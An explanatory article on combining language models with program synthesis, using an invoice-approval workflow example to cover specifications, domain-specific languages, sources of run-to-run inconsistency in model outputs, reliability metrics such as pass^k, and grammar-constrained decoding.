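# Combining language models with program synthesis for consistent and repairable automation

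## What is program synthesis, and what does a language model add to it?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that meets a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, for most of that time using symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to structured expressions such as programs, grammars and logical formulas. Large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, have since made another approach possible, in which a person types a request in ordinary words and the model writes the code. Systems that combine the two approaches are called neurosymbolic. One use for them is automating office work, where they turn a plain request into a workflow, a procedure made of steps, conditions and calls to other software. The people who depend on a workflow expect it to run the same way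 every time.

### One program for every input

Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), in *Program Synthesis*, a book-length survey of the field, define the task as finding a program in some programming language that satisfies what the user wants, as far as a specification expresses it. Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, for a course at Carnegie Mellon, writes the same thing as a formula:

∃P. ∀x. φ(x, P(x))

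A program synthesizer looks for a program P such that, for every input x, the condition φ holds between x and the output P(x). The condition φ is the specification. A single program has to work for all inputs, including those that nobody thought of when writing the request. Le Goues gives the example of finding the largest number m in a list. The specification requires that m be in the list and that no number in the list be larger. It contains no loop or other hint of how to find m, so the synthesizer has to supply the method.

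Compilers and program synthesizers both turn one description of a computation into another. According to Solar-Lezama's MIT course notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), a compiler applies transformation rules on a fixed schedule, while a synthesizer searches possible programs for one that meets the requirements. Solar-Lezama concedes that the distinction is not sharp, since some compilers also search.

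### An invoice workflow in five functions

Suppose an office manager types this request: "When an invoice over 5,000 euros arrives, ask the manager to approve it, then file it." To turn the request into a program, a system needs a language to write it in. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language built for one kind of task, and its grammar is the set of rules that define which programs are valid in it. In the grammar below, which belongs to a DSL invented for this example, each line lists what can replace the name on its left.

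```
workflow ::= on_invoice(steps)
steps    ::= step  |  step; steps
step     ::= if_amount_over(AMOUNT, steps)
          |  request_approval(PERSON)
          |  file_document()
          |  notify(PERSON)
PERSON   ::= manager  |  accountant
AMOUNT   ::= any whole number of euros
```

The function `on_invoice` runs the steps inside it whenever an invoice arrives, and `if_amount_over` runs its own steps only if the invoice exceeds the amount. `request_approval` sends the invoice to a person and waits for an answer; a refusal ends the workflow. `file_document` puts the invoice in the archive and `notify` sends someone a message. In this language the request becomes:

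```
on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, request_approval(manager); file_document()))
```

Software that checks or edits programs seldom works on such a line of characters. It works on the syntax tree, which shows the parts of the program and how they nest, without regard to spelling or layout:

```
on_invoice
└── if_amount_over
    ├── 5000
    └── steps
        ├── request_approval
        │   └── manager
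        └── file_document
```

Trees make it possible to compare the structure of two workflows. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), a case study of an application that generates workflows from text, uses a version of tree edit distance, which counts the node insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other. A workflow with a limit of 500 instead of 5,000 is only one replacement away from the tree above, even though the mistake is serious for the office.

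Every position in the tree also has a type, the kind of value that it accepts. `request_approval` takes a person, so `request_approval(5000)` is an error even though the function exists and has the right number of arguments. A validator is a program that checks such things against fixed rules. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) describes one from an IBM product that turns requests into workflows. This "Fact-checker" checks that each action in the generated workflow exists and that its inputs have the types it expects. The paper separates this kind of validity from whether the workflow does what the user wanted, because a workflow can pass every structural check and still contain the wrong actions.

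Real systems also use small languages like the five-function example. *FLOW-BENCH* (Duesterwald, Huo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 101 workflow-building tests from IBM, writes each workflow in a subset of Python that has only assignments, if-statements, loops and function calls. Some steps are tasks for a human, such as a manager's approval. Commercial tools expect a much wordier notation, BPMN, and ordinary code translates between the two. One three-step workflow takes 3,151 characters in BPMN and 148 in the Python subset, so a model that writes the short form has far fewer chances to make a mistake.

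### Logic, examples, demonstrations and words

The invoice request is a specification in words, and it is a loose one. To state it in logic, let the input x consist of the invoice amount and the answer that the manager would give, and let P(x) be the list of actions that the workflow carries out. Then φ has to cover these cases:

- amount over 5,000 and the manager agrees: ask the manager, then file;
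- amount over 5,000 and the manager refuses: ask the manager, and do nothing more;
- amount of 5,000 or less: do nothing.

Nobody could confidently infer the second and third cases from the request. The office may want small invoices filed too, just without the approval. Writing the specification in logic has the advantage of forcing someone to decide, but the three cases together are already longer than the program. Gulwani and colleagues report that writing a complete formal specification often turned out to be as complicated as writing the program itself.

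Input-output examples take less work from the user. A user might specify that an invoice of 6,200 euros goes to the manager and, once approved, to the archive, and that nothing happens to an invoice of 4,000 euros. But a workflow with any whole-euro limit from 4,000 to 6,199 fits both examples, so there are 2,200 possible programs that differ only in that number. The ambiguity can be far worse in a richer language. Gulwani and colleagues say that millions of programs in one spreadsheet language fit the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", and most of them don't do what the user had in mind.

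A demonstration, or trace, records the steps as well as the result. For instance, a clerk processes one invoice on screen and the system generalises from the recording. This gives a synthesizer more information than an example does, but it takes the clerk more work. A description in words takes the user the least effort but is the most ambiguous, and for most of the field's history synthesizers could do the least with it.

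### From Church's problem to the spreadsheet

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that would turn a logical formula into a circuit satisfying it for every possible input. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared line. The formula requires that the arbiter never grant the line to both devices at once and that it eventually grant every request. An arbiter that simply alternates between the devices, regardless of requests, satisfies the formula, though an engineer might not be happy with it.

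Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. A winning strategy for the system is the circuit. Their method was impractical because the first step, translating the formula into a state machine, could take time beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer called attempts at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". Usable tools came decades later and relied on more restricted logics.

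The first synthesizers for ordinary programs date from the same years. Waldinger and Lee (1969), in *PROW*, described a system that took a specification in predicate calculus, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", found an algorithm by proving a theorem, and translated the algorithm into a LISP program. They wrote that because the algorithm came from a proof, the programs had no logical errors and needed no debugging. Green, in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed that a theorem prover named QA3 could also write simple programs. But the proof guaranteed only that a program met its specification, and complete specifications were so hard to write that later researchers turned towards examples and demonstrations.

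That line of work reached a mass audience through spreadsheets. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, began with a study of online help forums, where users most often explained what they wanted by giving examples. In one exchange, a user needed to extract phone numbers from untidy text. An expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, but failed on a row without a bracket. The second worked outward from the first hyphen, but failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third looked for the pattern of a phone number, and worked. Gulwani's system took over the expert's role. Each round took less than a tenth of a second on average, and the system typically needed one to four rounds, with the user adding an example each time the program went wrong.

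Much of the speed came from the DSL. Gulwani made the language rich enough for the tasks on the forums but left out features that would have slowed the search, such as "either this pattern or that one" inside a text pattern. According to Microsoft, the work ships as the Flash Fill feature of Excel 2013. Solar-Lezama counts it as the first commercial application of program synthesis.

### What a language model adds

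A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The network takes in the request and everything written so far and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For a request q, the probability of a complete text made of tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

p(y₁…yₙ | q) = p(y₁ | q) · p(y₂ | q, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | q, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

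Suppose the model has written `request_` in the invoice workflow. It might give `approval` a probability of 90% and `signature` 3%. Choosing `signature` would produce `request_signature`, a sensible function name that isn't in the DSL. The product of probabilities has no term for the list of functions, the types or φ. If the model writes valid programs, it is because training made them likely.

A language model lets program synthesis work from natural-language descriptions. Solar-Lezama notes that before language models, search techniques could not use natural language and produced only fairly small programs. A model can connect both "ask the manager to approve it" and "get sign-off from the boss" with an approval step, without anyone writing a rule for either phrase. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri judges that token-by-token generation has worked remarkably well for code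 that calls existing functions in familiar ways, but sees more trouble with unfamiliar program structures, intricate requirements, and keeping a large body of generated code consistent.

Neural networks can also measure how similar texts are in meaning. They represent each text as an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. "Get sign-off from the boss" shares few letters with `request_approval`, but its embedding should lie nearer to that function's description than to that of `file_document`. Duesterwald and colleagues compared embeddings with edit distance, which counts differing characters, for finding the functions a request needs in a large catalogue. With ten candidates retrieved per request, edit distance found 73% of the functions the workflows needed and embeddings found 93%.

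### Where each falls short alone

A symbolic synthesizer that tries programs one after another soon has too many to try, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In the invoice language without conditions, each step can take five forms: an approval or a notification for either of two people, or filing. That allows 25 workflows of two steps and 9,765,625 of ten. Adding one function without arguments raises the number of ten-step workflows to about 60 million. Company catalogues may hold thousands of functions, according to Duesterwald and colleagues, and just 1,000 functions allow 10¹⁵ sequences of five steps. Good search methods skip most of these, but they do not eliminate the growth. In 2017 Gulwani and colleagues reported that the largest space a leading program optimiser could then explore held 10⁷⁹ programs, while a search for an expert version of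 one standard cryptographic function would involve 10⁵⁹⁴³. A synthesizer of this kind also needs a specification precise enough to test candidates against, which an office manager's sentence does not provide.

A language model can accept the sentence, but its outputs "come with no guarantees" (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026, *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*), so a person or a tool has to check them. The risk is greatest when the task requires an unusual language. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) gave models the grammar of a small DSL in the prompt and asked for programs in it. The models kept using common text functions, such as `split` and `upper`, that the grammar did not contain. Even the best model solved at most a third of the tasks outright, and asking again mostly produced the same mistakes. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is well behind the best models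 of late 2026, so the one-third figure is weak evidence about current systems. The underlying problem is more likely to persist, because a company's private DSL will be rare in any model's training data.

Tests on business workflows support the same conclusion. *Chat2Workflow* (2026), a benchmark built from real business cases, found that leading models often captured the general intent of a request but struggled to produce workflows that were correct, stable and able to run. At IBM, Wrenn and colleagues first had each of six models write the whole workflow at once, with up to two rounds of correction by default. Depending on the model, between 31.5% and 82.8% of the workflows were structurally valid. Having the models build the workflow in stages raised the range to between 74.1% and 97.8%. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026. Even at 97.8%, roughly one workflow in 45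 was malformed, and the structurally valid ones might still not do what the user meant.

### Five places for symbolic structure

Symbolic structure can be used at five places between the office manager's sentence and a filed invoice. While the model writes, software can block every token that cannot lead to a valid program, so that `request_` has only one possible continuation. If the model uses a name that does not exist, such as `send_to_boss`, software can match its words to a real function, here `request_approval`. During search, a synthesizer can use the model's drafts to guide where it looks, test its own candidates against the specification, and use each failure to narrow what it tries next. During repair, a tool can change the one wrong node in a nearly correct program tree, such as a limit of 500, and leave the approval and filing steps unchanged. At execution, the finished workflow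 can run as ordinary code with few or no calls to the model, so that two identical invoices a month apart take the same path.

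## Why do language models give different answers to the same request?

An office manager could send the invoice request to a language model twice and get two different workflows. In one, `file_document()` is inside the condition, so the office files only invoices over 5,000 euros. In the other, it comes after the condition, so the office files smaller invoices too. This is run-to-run inconsistency, where the same input gives different outputs.

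Two other failures can look much the same to the manager. The first is sensitivity to wording. A colleague might write "Invoices above 5,000 euros need the manager's sign-off before filing" and get a different workflow because of the new phrasing. The second is applying a rule unevenly across cases. If the office has the model decide about each invoice as it arrives, instead of using a workflow, the model might apply the 5,000-euro limit to one supplier's invoices and miss it on another's. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, uses "consistency" only for repeated runs of one task and "robustness" for performance under paraphrases and changed formats. Removing randomness from a model fixes only run-to-run inconsistency, although people tend to blame all of these failures on randomness.

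### Sampling and temperature

Most software picks each next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the model has written `on_invoice(if_amount_over(5000, request_approval(manager)`. A semicolon here keeps the next step inside the condition, while a closing bracket ends it. If the semicolon has a probability of 70% and the bracket 30%, about three runs in ten will produce the bracket and go on to file every invoice, not only those over 5000.

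A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. The network first produces a score yᵢ for each token i, and software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give as follows, with T for the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities. The ratio of semicolons to brackets grows from 7:3 to 49:9, so the bracket appears in about 16% of runs instead of 30%. Raising T to 2 raises the bracket's share to about 40%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest score, which should be the semicolon every time.

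Users can't set the temperature to zero on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* when they tried to hold the temperature at zero across 15 models.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Researchers noticed early that language models can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times and ran the resulting programs on the same tests. At the default temperature of 1, between 47.56% and 75.76% of the problems, depending on the collection, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this variation but did not eliminate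 it.

Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero, and accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question, and it reached the same final answer every time for only half of them. Longer outputs tended to be less stable. The variation disappeared when the researchers ran a small model on their own hardware without the optimisations that commercial servers use for speed, which suggests that these optimisations may contribute to it.

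The explanation starts with rounding. A language model adds up a huge number of terms for every token, and the order of addition can change the result because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

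According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI lab Thinking Machines published in September 2025, the computation of a next token normally contains no operation that depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time. The timing of the cores therefore does not explain why the order of the sums changes between two identical requests, although many people assumed that it did.

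The lab traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up the work to suit the batch. In a large batch, one core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a kernel may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the rounding slightly. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can swap their order, and the two answers diverge from that point.

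To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero and with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

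Making a model's answers repeatable slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, puts the loss of throughput at roughly 33% and adds that hosted models still come with no guarantee of determinism. It quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". An office that uses a hosted model can't install batch-invariant kernels.

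Even on an office's own server, the kernels guarantee identical answers only under narrow conditions. Thinking Machines notes that a different GPU or software version may return a different value. The answer can also still change when a colleague words the request differently, and the kernels reproduce wrong workflows as consistently as correct ones.

### What varies when a task is repeated

Consistency depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, put the same multiple-choice questions to open models ten times at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same choice at least nine times out of ten. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. Llama-3-8B's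 consistency fell from 53% at a temperature of 0.3 to 11% at 1.0. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters stayed between 87% and 99% on a general-knowledge test at all three temperatures.

An overall score can completely hide this inconsistency. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on nearly half the questions, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across repetitions because it lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

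Choosing one letter out of four is also about the simplest output a model can give. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is closer to office work. It studies agents, systems in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as `send_email` or `create_calendar_event`. Yagubyan built ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs.

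Yagubyan scored the order of tools and their arguments separately. The order score is calculated by dividing the edit distance between two lists of tool names by the length of the longer list, then subtracting the result from one. If one run calls `request_approval` and `file_document`, and another calls `notify` between them, the lists differ by one edit and the longer has three names, so the score is 2/3. The argument score is the number of matching name-value pairs in two calls divided by the number of distinct pairs across both. Two calendar entries that agree on date and time but not on title share two of four distinct pairs and score 0.5. The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The closing messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

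Runs that kept to the same tools were also more often right. Conditions with an order score of at least 0.90 had 90.2% correct runs, against 61.2% for the rest, whereas argument scores did not predict correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That may hold for the phrasing of a search query, but the grading checked only certain key arguments against a pattern, and in the invoice workflow a change in one argument could replace 5,000 with 500. Yagubyan also reports that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average. Without runs at temperature zero, it is unclear how much of the variation came from sampling.

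Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever they could. They ran each task five times, using 165 general-assistant agent tasks and 26 from airline customer service. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Scores were low for all 15 models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest this may be because a more capable model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs can vary more. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

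### Counting successes over several tries

Whether a model that succeeds nine times out of ten is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Programmers who can test each attempt need only one success, and for them the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. An office that runs a procedure unattended needs every try to succeed. For that case *τ-bench* (2024), the source of the customer-service tasks above, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

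pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model passes a task 90% of the time, it has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight.

In practice p is unknown, and testers estimate both measures from n tries of which c succeeded. They count how many of the possible groups of k tries contain only successes, or only failures:

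pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With five successes in six tries, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six include a success. But only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Testers then average the results over all tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one run. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

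Both calculations assume independent errors, but errors can share a cause. Suppose the model misreads 2% of requests at the outset, gets every step of those wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step still succeeds 98% of the time, but so does the whole task. If instead no two failures ever fall in the same run, a 2% failure rate at each of 20 steps makes 40% of runs fail. A 98% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 60% to 98% for the whole task. The calculation also treats every error as final, while an agent that gets an error message from a tool may correct itself. On the other hand, a step late in a long task may be harder than the same step early on.

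Repeated tries behave in a similar way. A score of 90% on a set of tasks could mean that the model passes each task nine times out of ten, which gives a 43% chance of passing all eight of eight tries (pass^8). It could also mean that the model always passes 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest, which gives a pass^8 of 90%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best current models are close to the second pattern. The researchers, from Google, gave 18 models six tries at each of 544 questions that people find easy. The middle column below is the first column raised to the fourth power, the result expected if all questions were equally hard for the model. The other columns are from the paper.

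| Model | Right on one try | Right four times running, if all questions were equally hard | Right four times running, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely changes its answers to these short questions, so it usually repeats its mistakes. Retrying or lowering the temperature wouldn't help much with those. The smaller GPT-6 Luna could benefit far more from consistent output.

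### The same request in other words

"Ask the manager to approve it" and "get the manager's sign-off" are different sequences of tokens. A model computes next-token probabilities separately for each, and although training tends to make these probabilities similar, it doesn't guarantee that they are equal. When two possible next tokens, such as a semicolon and a bracket, are almost equally likely, rephrasing the request can change which one the model chooses, even on a deterministic server.

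Rabanser and colleagues tested how models handle rewording by giving them five paraphrases of every task and dividing the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording. The ratio varied widely between models and improved modestly in the latest ones. The same models coped well with injected faults such as failed tool calls, even though a failed call is a real obstacle and a paraphrase is not. A failed call usually produces an error message that the agent can react to, while a misreading doesn't.

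The size of the effect also depends on what one measures. Didenko and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 100 versions of the prompt for a multiple-choice test. The best and worst versions differed by about 10% on average within a subject, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Someone choosing a model can therefore worry less about the prompt's wording than someone who has to write the prompt.

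Different wordings sometimes justify different answers. The colleague's sentence, "Invoices above 5,000 euros need the manager's sign-off before filing", suggests more strongly than the manager's that small invoices get filed as well. A system that gave the same workflow for both could be ignoring a real difference in meaning. Where a request leaves a question open, the model has to choose an answer and may choose differently each time. In Yagubyan's tests, vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" had an argument score of 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified ones. The choice of model had no significant effect on that score. Vagueness therefore also contributes to inconsistency between runs, and a more precise request reduces it without changing the model.

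### One rule, many cases

A program that contains `if_amount_over(5000, …)` compares a single number with 5,000, so the supplier's name and the layout of the invoice can't affect the comparison. But when a language model reads the invoice and makes the decision directly, everything in the text goes into the same computation and can shift the result.

Even the labels on the possible answers can affect which one a model chooses. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which an early model, LLaMA-30B, answered 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the options A to D. The model chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%. If an office asked such a model to choose between "A: ask the manager" and "B: do nothing" for each invoice, the order of the options would influence how many invoices the manager saw.

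Kelly and colleagues designed their test to expose uneven performance on related cases. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, whose members require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all four tries at all four questions in a family had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best result was 92.4%. Most of that drop comes from having to get the related questions right, rather than from repetition, since these models got a single question right four times in a row in 94% to 97.5% of cases.

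These errors were close to independent. If errors within families had been completely unrelated, the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon would have been 77.4%, and the measured figure was 80.5%. Among the twelve best models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six tries. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and the researchers report no reason for this. A clerk who finds that three invoices were handled correctly therefore knows less about the fourth than one might expect.

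The 85.8% figure is not an error rate for office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. More than half of the questions also involve images, and visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

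A model's consistency can also depend on the type of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, groups its tasks as "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks. An office that tested an agent only on invoices that should be approved would learn little about how it handles invoices that should be rejected.

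### Repeatable and wrong

GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at the 18 "divert" tasks, so its pass^3 and pass@3 were both zero.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, which can make it consistently wrong. If the wrong token has a probability of 55% and the right one 45%, sampling gets the step right in 45% of runs, while temperature zero never does. Pinhanez and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered the temperature of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 1.0 to 0.3. The share of questions it answered consistently rose from 34% to 74%, but its average accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 48.5%. It was consistently right on 41% of the questions, up from 24%, and consistently wrong on 33%, up from 10%. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, was consistent on 99% of questions at the lower temperature and consistently wrong on 29%.

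A tester who finds a repeatable error can reproduce it and check that a correction works. But someone has to find the error first, and getting the same answer on every run doesn't reveal it. The same is true of a workflow that a model writes once and that then runs as ordinary code. If the limit is set to 500 euros instead of 5,000, every 600-euro invoice will go to the manager until someone notices the mistake.

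## How do grammars, types and schemas keep a model's output valid?

Some mistakes in a workflow, such as a call to the nonexistent function `request_signature`, are wrong whatever the office wants. Constrained decoding prevents such mistakes by blocking invalid tokens while the model writes, without retraining the model. The rules that determine which tokens are valid can come from a grammar, a type system or a schema, which describes the fields, tables or columns in a dataset.

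### Blocking tokens one step at a time

A completion engine is the software that works out what may come next. It takes a partial program and returns everything that can follow. An ordinary validator can't do this, because it judges finished programs and would reject `on_invoice(if_amount_` as broken. The completion engine has to determine whether any further text could turn this beginning into a valid program. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, call the set of beginnings that pass this test the prefix language of L, where L is the set of valid programs:

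Lᵖ = { s | there is a text s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }

Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The completion engine finds the tokens that keep the text inside Lᵖ.
3. Software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is the "mask", and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Software picks one of the remaining tokens and appends it.

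If s is the text so far and Z(s) is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token t gets the new probability

p′(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s)

The model can emit the end-of-text token only once the program is complete. Since every step stays inside Lᵖ, the finished program must be valid. The guarantee fails only if generation hits a time or length limit before the program is complete.

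### Two layers of rules

*Synchromesh* (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022), an early general system of this kind, includes completion engines for three languages: SQL for database queries, Vega-Lite for charts and SMCalFlow for calendar requests. Each engine has two layers.

The context-free layer enforces the grammar. A tool derives this layer from the language's parser, the program that turns text into a syntax tree, so programmers don't have to write it. The tool feeds the partial program to the parser, looks up the state the parser has reached and lists the kinds of words that can follow.

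The context-sensitive layer covers rules that depend on the rest of the program or on the user's data. Experts write this layer separately for each language. If an SQL query uses `U` as a short name for the table `User`, the engine allows only that table's columns after `U.`. The Vega-Lite engine checks the user's data to see which types suit each field, because a wrong type produces an empty chart with no error message.

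The SQL engine also restricts numbers to those in the user's question and a few common ones such as 0 and 1. The same rule would help the invoice office, whose grammar accepts any whole number of euros, by preventing a model from writing a limit of 500 when the request says 5,000. The engine can't block the token `500`, because `5000` begins with it, but it can block the comma that would end the number too early. The rule would not prevent this error if the request mentioned both amounts.

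### When tokens don't line up

A model's tokens rarely match the words of a programming language. The model might write `manager` as one token or as `man` and `ager`, and its vocabulary might also contain `manager)`, which includes the closing bracket. Synchromesh handles this with derivatives, which Janusz Brzozowski introduced in 1964. The derivative of a set of strings S with respect to a string u is whatever is left to write after u:

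u⁻¹S = { v | uv is in S }

After `request_approval(`, the set S contains `manager` and `accountant`. Its derivative with respect to `man` contains only `ager`, so `man` is allowed. The derivative with respect to `boss` is empty, so `boss` is blocked. For `manager)`, the software removes the complete word `manager`, then queries the completion engine for what can follow it. The engine returns a closing bracket, so the token is allowed. In practice S is a regular expression, a pattern that can stand for infinitely many strings, such as all whole numbers.

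Suppose the request said "get sign-off from the boss" and the model has just written `request_approval(`. With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Left to write | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `boss` | 50% | no valid ending | 0% |
| `manager` | 24% | word complete | 60% |
| `manager)` | 8% | word and bracket complete | 20% |
| `man` | 4% | `ager` | 10% |
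| `acc` | 4% | `ountant` | 10% |
| all others | 10% | no valid ending | 0% |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 40%, so the software divides each token's probability by 0.4. Nine runs in ten now ask the manager, and one in ten asks the accountant. A semicolon and a closing bracket are both valid, so the choice between them stays as random as before, and that choice determines whether the office files small invoices.

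Many tokens in the vocabulary begin with the same letters, so checking those letters once for all of them can save time at each step. With GPT-3, checking the vocabulary at every step added 8% to the generation time on average.

### Valid charts that show the wrong thing

Poesia and colleagues tested the decoder on GPT-3 and on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on more code. Both models are years out of date, so the figures don't represent current models, but the same pattern has appeared since. The table shows Codex with and without the decoding constraints. It leaves out the other half of Synchromesh, which selects examples for the prompt.

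| Language | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Correct, free | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 73% | 85% | 56% | 61% |
| Vega-Lite | 87% | 99% | 39% | 40% |
| SMCalFlow | 79% | 97% | 45% | 46% |

A SQL query counted as correct if it returned the right result. Programs in the other two languages had to match a reference exactly, so the test may have marked down some good programs that were written differently. Even so, a gain of 12 percentage points in valid charts brought a gain of only one point in correct charts. With the smaller of two GPT-3 models, valid charts rose from 55% to 100%, and correct charts rose from 14% to 17%.

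The individual errors help explain the difference. In one SQL query, GPT-3 had the right plan but swapped the column names of two tables. The mask allowed only the columns of the right table, which made the query correct. In a chart task, the user wanted a separate scatter plot for each region of origin. GPT-3 wrote the chart type `scatterplot`, which Vega-Lite doesn't have. Masking replaced it with the valid type `point`, but the output was still a single chart, with the points coloured by origin. A mask can correct a detail when the plan is right and few options remain for that detail, but it can't change the plan.

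An alternative is to generate several programs and discard the invalid ones. Codex needed three tries per question to reach the same 85% chance of a valid SQL query. In the other two languages, the chance was still below 93% after five tries.

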